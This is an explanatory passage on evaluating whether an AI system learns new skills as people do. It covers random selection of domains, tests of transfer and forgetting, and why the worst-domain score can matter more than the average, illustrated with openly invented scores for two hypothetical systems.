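The developer should hand over one complete system, including its harness and standing instructions, before anyone chooses the domains. The system can then change its own notes or weights as it learns, but the developer can't add a bookkeeping tool after hearing that bookkeeping is one of the domains. Someone else draws up a list of perhaps forty domains that beginners can learn in a few days and picks five at random. If the system already knows one of the five, the tester needs an unfamiliar version, such as bookkeeping under invented tax rules.

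The system and the people get the same materials and equal budgets, as in the engine test. Each person should attempt all five domains, because if one person learned engine repair and another learned Portuguese, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could learn both.

A basic test of transfer and damage needs only two copies of the system. One learns engines and then Portuguese, while the other learns only Portuguese. If the first copy passes 13 of 20 Portuguese exercises and the second passes 12, learning engines has made no clear difference, as we would expect with a person. The tester then retests the first copy on engines. If it repaired 14 of 20 before learning Portuguese and now repairs 6, the later learning has done serious damage, and the system isn't accumulating skills as people do. Repeating the experiment in the opposite order would show whether learning engines damages Portuguese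 as much.

### When the average and the worst domain disagree

The tester still has to combine the five results. The invented gains below, for two systems called Kestrel and Plover and for a group of adults, are percentage-point increases in the success rate after instruction and practice.

| Domain | Kestrel | Plover | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine diagnosis | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Bookkeeping | 75 | 50 | 50 |
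| Portuguese | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Bridge | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Dressmaking patterns | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| **Average** | **57** | **44** | **45** |
| **Worst domain** | **0** | **40** | **40** |

Kestrel's average score is well above the adults' and Plover's is just below it, but on the worst domain Kestrel scores zero while Plover matches the adults. A company that needs help with engines and accounts should choose Kestrel. But the claim that a system can learn new skills in general also covers domains that haven't been tested, and Kestrel's zero is strong evidence against that claim. To assess it, I would give the worst domain more weight and publish all five results.

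Someone other than the developer has to draw the domains. If the developer had chosen them and left out dressmaking, Kestrel's worst result would have been 60, and it would have won on both measures.

The worst score tends to understate the true gain, because the lowest of five uncertain scores has usually been lowered by chance. With 20 attempts before instruction and 20 after, chance alone can easily move a gain by 15 points. A system that truly gained 45 points in all five domains would have a worst result of about 28 on average. The tester can correct for this by testing the weakest domain again with fresh problems and using only the second result.

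The adults' 40 is also misleading because it is the lowest group average. One person may be very bad at bridge and another at Portuguese, and averaging across people partly hides these weaknesses. If the tester instead used each adult's worst domain, the typical figure might be only 20. Plover would then be a more even learner than most of the adults, while Kestrel would still have a gap that few of them share.
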